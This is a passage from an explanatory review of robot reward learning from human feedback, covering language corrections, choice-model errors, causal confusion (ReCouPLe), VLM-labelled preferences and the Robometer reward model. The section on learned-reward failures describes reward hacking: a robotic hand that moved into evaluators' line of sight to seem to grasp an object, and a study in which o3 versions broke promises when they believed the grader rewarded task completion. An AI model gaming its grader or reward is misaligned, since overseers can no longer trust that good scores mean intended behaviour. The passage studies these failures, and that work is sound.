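Rankings and sliders still require people to watch at least two trajectories. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) let a person watch one trajectory and say how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

The program must first learn what such sentences mean for the robot. The researchers trained it on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. One neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, or vector, and a language model does the same for each sentence. Training adjusts both so that the sentence's vector points in the same direction as the difference between the two trajectories' vectors. The sentences only describe differences, so this stage needs no data on what anyone prefers.

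When a user later says "move farther from the stove", the program adds the numbers that encode the sentence to those that encode the trajectory on screen. The sum represents an imaginary trajectory that is farther from the stove. The program then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to update the reward model as if the user had compared the two trajectories and picked the imaginary one.

The program also learns from what the user did not say. The user could have asked for more speed or a higher arm but mentioned the stove, so the program assumes that moving away from the stove would improve the trajectory most. It creates imaginary trajectories for a sample of other sentences the user could have said and treats the stove version as preferred to each of them. This extracts much more information from one sentence, but a user who mentions whatever is easiest to put into words, rather than what matters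 most to them, would mislead the robot.

Yang and colleagues tested the method with two simulated robot arms, one picking up a cube and the other pressing a button. On new examples, the program matched sentences to the correct direction of change about 85% of the time for the first arm and 83% for the second. The simulated users were more likely to comment on whatever would raise their reward most. The method is built on the same assumption about people, so these simulations didn't test what happens when people choose their comments differently.

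The team also compared language with two-way choices in a study with people and a real robot. Learning from language was 11.3% more time-efficient, and participants gave it a 23.9% higher subjective score on average. In his 2025 overview, Bıyık describes language-based learning as almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons in "wall-clock time". He attributes this to users watching only one trajectory instead of two, but gives no measurement. Halving the viewing would double the speed only if watching took up all the time and both methods needed the same number of questions. Users also need time to put a request into words. The 11.3% figure is the better guide to the time people save because it was measured with users.

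### When the choice model is wrong

All of these methods use a model of the person to interpret answers, so an error in the model can distort the interpretation of every answer. The same is true of Bıyık's work on exoskeleton gait preferences and on learning from people's interventions. In their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues wrote that their approach "is limited by the accuracy of this model" and proposed learning a separate model for each user.

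More data does not necessarily help. Suppose a robot can carry plates quickly, with a 5% chance of breaking one, or slowly, which takes a minute longer. The user minds a broken plate as much as losing ten minutes, so the risk is equivalent to losing half a minute on average, and the quick run is the better choice. But if a 5% risk feels like 13%, the quick run seems as bad as losing 1.3 minutes, and the user picks the slow one. A robot using the Bradley-Terry model would take this as evidence that the user minds a broken plate more than losing 20 minutes. If the user gave the same answer again, the robot would become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

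Some mismatches do little harm. In a simulation in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, the answers came from five reward functions, while the program assumed one, three, five or seven. It did significantly worse only when it assumed one. The robot that got in people's way in the cup-stacking experiment also had a model too simple to represent what they were doing.

These results favour flexible choice models, but such models have more parameters to estimate from the same few answers. Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot using their risk-aware model could overfit if it has too little data, mistaking chance patterns in someone's choices for lasting traits.

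## When the learned reward is wrong

A robot can learn the wrong reward function even when its choice model is right and the person never makes a mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), which Bıyık wrote with 31 others, surveys this and many other ways training on people's judgments can fail. The paper is mainly about language models, but several of the problems apply equally to robots.

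They sorted the problems by the three stages of RLHF. People may give poor feedback. The reward model may learn the wrong thing from good feedback. The policy, the trained system's rule for choosing actions, may fail in new situations even if every reward during training was correct.

Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if better methods within RLHF could deal with it. They call it fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Developers can still reduce a fundamental problem, but they also need other safeguards. The authors describe the distinction as soft. These are some of the problems that matter most for robots:

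| Stage | Problem | Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | People can't see everything that matters | Tractable | Developers can show people all that the policy observes |
| Feedback | A comparison doesn't show how strong a preference is | Fundamental | Richer answers take more effort |
| Reward model | Several reward functions can fit the same correct answers | Fundamental | No finite set of examples covers every situation |
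| Reward model | Policies exploit errors in the reward (reward hacking) | Fundamental | Any imperfect reward leaves room for it |
| Reward model and policy together | The policy stops producing behaviour that the reward model underrates, so nobody can correct the error | Tractable | Developers can update the two in step |

The survey illustrates the first problem with a robotic hand. People judged its attempts to grasp an object by looking at two-dimensional images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object, because the two looked the same in the images. A second camera angle would probably have shown the difference.

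The second problem remains even if people see all the options. Suppose someone always rates action A at 1. Action B is worth 10 to them, but they notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it 0. A then wins 60% of the comparisons, although B's average rating is 4 and A's is 1. A slider like the one Wilde and colleagues tested would record that the gap is larger when B wins, but Casper and colleagues point out that it needs a more complicated model of each person.

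The survey, which describes the state of knowledge in 2023, includes an example scenario in which a system trained with RLHF pursues the mechanism delivering the reward instead of the intended goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since measured a related tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 language model that had received no safety training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they tested how much each version's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, would reward.

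The researchers trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty, and in the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which finishing required breaking an explicit promise. With a version from late in o3's reinforcement learning, the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The strength of this trend varied between tests, and the experiment involved no robots or human comparisons. A policy can also exploit a flawed reward without any beliefs about a grader, as the robotic hand did.

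A tendency to please the grader is hard to detect because it looks identical to doing what the developers want as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. Robot reward models have a similar problem when two features of a scene always appear together.

### Learning the wrong feature

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In each question, the person chooses between a large red box and a small blue one, and always picks the large one. A reward model that scores redness would fit every answer, but a robot using it would later choose a small red box over a large blue one. This is causal confusion, in which a reward model relies on something that merely accompanied preferred behaviour in the training data.

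If the robot could show the person a large blue box and a small red one, a question or two would establish whether size or color explains the person's answers. Choosing questions by information gain could find that pair if the robot's belief included both explanations and the pair was available. A fixed set of recordings may not contain such a pair, and more answers about large red boxes can't distinguish the two explanations.

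Hwang and colleagues, working in Bıyık's department at USC, instead ask people for a short reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, represents the trajectories, the task description and the reason as vectors. The language method of Yang and colleagues also represents trajectories and sentences as vectors, but ReCouPLe trains only the network for trajectories. The reward is the dot product of the trajectory's vector and the task's vector, so the program multiplies them number by number and adds up the results.

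The reason's vector serves as a direction in this space. The program splits each trajectory's vector into a part that lies along that direction and a part at right angles to it. The reward splits in the same way:

reward = part along the reason + part unrelated to the reason

The table shows invented rewards from two networks. Both give the large red cube a reward of 5 and the small blue cube a reward of 3, so ordinary preference learning can't distinguish the two networks.

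| What the network relies on | Large red cube | Small blue cube | Gap along the reason | Gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0 + 5 | 0 + 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Size | 2 + 3 | 0 + 3 | 2 | 0 |

ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry model only to the part of the reward along the reason. The colour network has no gap between the two options in that part, so it predicts a 50/50 choice and is penalised. A second penalty applies to any gap in the part unrelated to the reason. The size network avoids both penalties. A third term keeps the part along the reason from becoming the whole reward, so the reward can also reflect other things the task requires.

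A looser version of ReCouPLe also exists, which only requires the gap along the reason to be larger than the gap elsewhere. It suits cases where people have many different reasons or where the trajectories differ in other ways that matter.

The penalties alone don't guarantee the right answer, because the trajectory network has to learn what "larger" looks like. If the larger cube were red in every example, the network could store redness along the direction for "larger" and avoid both penalties. Training on several tasks at once makes this mistake harder. In the team's simulated tests, the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to place it in a bin, but the reason for choosing it was the same, so redness alone could not explain both sets of choices.

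### Tests with swapped colours

The team trained each method on 1,000 pairs per task and then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward model gave the correct trajectory the higher reward after the swap. Before the swap, every method scored at least 94%.

| Method | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, each task separately | 54% | 83% |
| Bradley-Terry, both tasks together | 60% | 82% |
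| Reasons as an additional training signal, without the split | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 94% |

The paper reports a gain of up to 1.5 times in reward accuracy, which matches the increase from 54% to 82% for picking. Compared with the Bradley-Terry model trained on both tasks, the gain is about 1.4 times. Using reasons without splitting the vector barely helped, so the split seems to matter more than the reasons themselves.

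ReCouPLe also benefited more from extra data than the Bradley-Terry model did. Increasing the number of pairs per task from 200 to 2,000 raised the strict version's accuracy on picking from 73% to 91%, and the two-task Bradley-Terry model's from 57% to 69%. With four tasks, however, the strict version was less accurate on pulling a cube, at 86% against 91% for the Bradley-Terry model.

These reward models received the size and colour of each cube as numbers. When the team used camera images instead, causal confusion was much worse. With two tasks, the Bradley-Terry models favoured the correct cube in only 17% of picking pairs, compared with 71% for the strict version of ReCouPLe.

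The gain of up to 2 times in policy success rate over the baselines comes from a different test, in which the reward models had to transfer to a new task. The team trained them on pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall, and lifting it over a wall. It then used them to score recorded attempts at lifting the puck without a wall, and trained policies on those scores. ReCouPLe's reward accuracy on the new task was still modest, at 63% to 66%, compared with about 55% for the baselines and 50% for guessing.

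A program, not people, supplied the preferences and reasons in these experiments, and all the tests were simulations. In the cube tasks, the program always chose the larger cube and gave its size as the reason. In the puck tasks, it calculated how much each part of the benchmark's reward, such as a firm grip, contributed to the better trajectory's advantage. It then picked one of those parts at random as the reason. Parts that contributed more were more likely to be picked, so the reasons were usually accurate.

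Real people may name something other than what drove their choice, which could mislead ReCouPLe as it could the method of Yang and colleagues. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect, but they show that the method needs relatively few of them. When only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason, the strict version still scored 78% on picking after the swap. Varying the wording with 16 paraphrases per task raised its score from 82% to 87%.

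People may not always have to explain which parts of a scene matter. In his 2025 overview, Bıyık describes how his group tracks people's eye gaze to find this out. He reports that this made imitation learning, in which a robot copies demonstrations, over 25% more data-efficient. That research concerns demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether gaze would prevent causal confusion in preference learning.

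### Letting a vision-language model answer

In ReCouPLe's tests, a program stood in for the person answering the questions. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model, an AI model that processes both images and text, to answer the comparisons instead of a person. Bıyık was a co-author, and most of the team worked at Carnegie Mellon University.

The user writes only a goal, such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole". As the robot practises, the program picks random pairs of images from the robot's attempts. The vision-language model describes how well each image meets the goal, then labels one as better or reports no difference. The program discards pairs without a difference and trains a reward model on the rest, using the Bradley-Terry model. The robot then practises with the new reward, producing new images to compare.

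Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and folding cloth. It beat all the rival methods that also used images and a written goal, including one that asked the vision-language model to score each image from 0 to 1. On every task except folding cloth, it also did at least as well as training on labels calculated from the benchmark's own reward.

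On one of the six tasks, sweeping a cube into a hole, the learned reward worked better than one trained on the benchmark's labels. Wang and colleagues suspect this was partly because the benchmark's handwritten reward also rewarded grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. A learned reward can therefore be closer to the goal than one an expert wrote.

The vision-language model's labels were right more often than wrong, but they were less reliable when the two options were nearly tied, as people's answers are. Wang and colleagues warn that biases in the vision-language model could carry over to the reward function and then to the robot's behaviour. They suggest examining that behaviour before using the robot where safety is critical.

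### One reward model for many robots

RL-VLM-F trains a new reward model for every task. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single reward model, Robometer, on over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Robometer starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It estimates the robot's progress at each frame of a video, given a written instruction.

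Its training combines three losses, or measures of error:

total loss = progress loss + preference loss + success loss

The success loss trains Robometer to recognise when the task is complete. For the progress loss, the team assumed that progress in a successful demonstration rises steadily from 0 to 1. In a clip of eight frames, for example, the fourth should score 0.5. But in a failed attempt, the robot might get halfway, drop the object and start again, so there is no simple progress score for each frame.

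The preference loss makes use of such failures. Robometer receives two videos and predicts which one better carries out the instruction. The team built the pairs in three ways:

- **A better attempt against a worse one.** Both videos have the same instruction, but one shows more progress, such as a successful demonstration paired with a failure.
- **The right instruction against the wrong one.** The videos show different tasks, and the one that matches the instruction wins. The other gets a progress score of 0 throughout.
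- **Forward against rewound.** The program plays part of a successful video backwards, so a robot that had picked up a cup appears to put it back or drop it. This technique comes from ReWiND, an earlier reward model from Bıyık's lab.

Robometer predicts preferences and progress through separate outputs, and robots normally learn from the progress score. The preference loss does not directly require the better video to have a higher progress score. The comparisons affect that score only through the parts of the network that both outputs share.

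Liang and colleagues measured how well the learned reward's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Training with the progress loss but no comparisons gave a result of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64.

### How much better the robots did

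The main rival was RoboReward, which also builds on a vision-language model but learned from about 45,000 trajectories and gives scores from 1 to 5. The team tested the models on new videos from three institutions, which none of them had seen in training. It reports two main gains:

- Robometer's scores followed the course of successful videos 14% more closely, on average, than those of the baselines. This is the gain in what the paper calls reward rank correlation. Against the larger version of RoboReward, the gain was 7% on the new videos and 12% on a set more like Robometer's training data.
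- Robometer was 32% better at telling successful attempts from worse ones. This figure follows from a ranking score of 0.66, against 0.50 for the smaller version of RoboReward. The paper's results table gives Robometer 0.64, which would make the gain 28%.

Part of the second gain comes from the larger dataset. When the team trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its ranking score was 0.55.

The team then used the scores to train robots, and compared the success rates with those of the best baseline for each use.

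| Use of the scores | Baselines | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on a real robot arm | RoboReward | 2.5 times |
| Learning from recorded good and bad attempts | RoboReward, and a reward only for success | 2.4 times |
| Finding recorded clips to imitate | RoboReward and two other search methods | 4.5 times |

In the first row, practice with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85% on a one-stage task and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With RoboReward, the robot reached 55% and 20%. The 2.5 comes from dividing Robometer's rate by RoboReward's on each task and averaging the two ratios. Pooling the tasks gives about 2.1. The differences are large, but the exact multiples are uncertain because each rate comes from 20 trials.

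In RoboReward's weaker result, the reward model often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The program then ended the attempt as a success, and the robot learned to repeat the mistake.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can miss rare or subtle failures and that, because it processes only a few frames of each video, it can also miss important events early in a long task. It can't detect force or an unstable grip until the result is visible. It also isn't trained to recognise dangerous situations, and the team suggests adding a separate output for this.

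### Task success and personal taste

Robometer's pairs need no new human annotation, so the team could build many of them. People had recorded the original demonstrations, and some datasets already had labels for success or progress, but nobody had to say which of two videos they liked better. The "preferred" video in a pair is therefore the one closer to completing the instruction.

Suppose the household robot described at the start brings a plate to the sink twice, once passing close to a child and once keeping well away. Both attempts succeed, so both count as full progress. The first way of building pairs requires a difference in progress, and the other two use different tasks or a rewound video. None of the three would teach Robometer which route the owner prefers.

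The version of RL-VLM-F that Wang and colleagues tested has a similar limit because it compares single images. A picture of a plate in the sink doesn't show how fast the robot carried it. An owner could write "keep away from the child" into the goal, but would have to think of every such wish in advance, which preference queries were meant to make unnecessary.

Liang and colleagues adapted Robometer to a new setting by training it further on about 11,000 robot successes and failures, which raised its ranking score there from 0.44 to 0.80. That is far more data than one owner could provide, and the labels described whether the robot had succeeded, not how an owner wanted it to behave.
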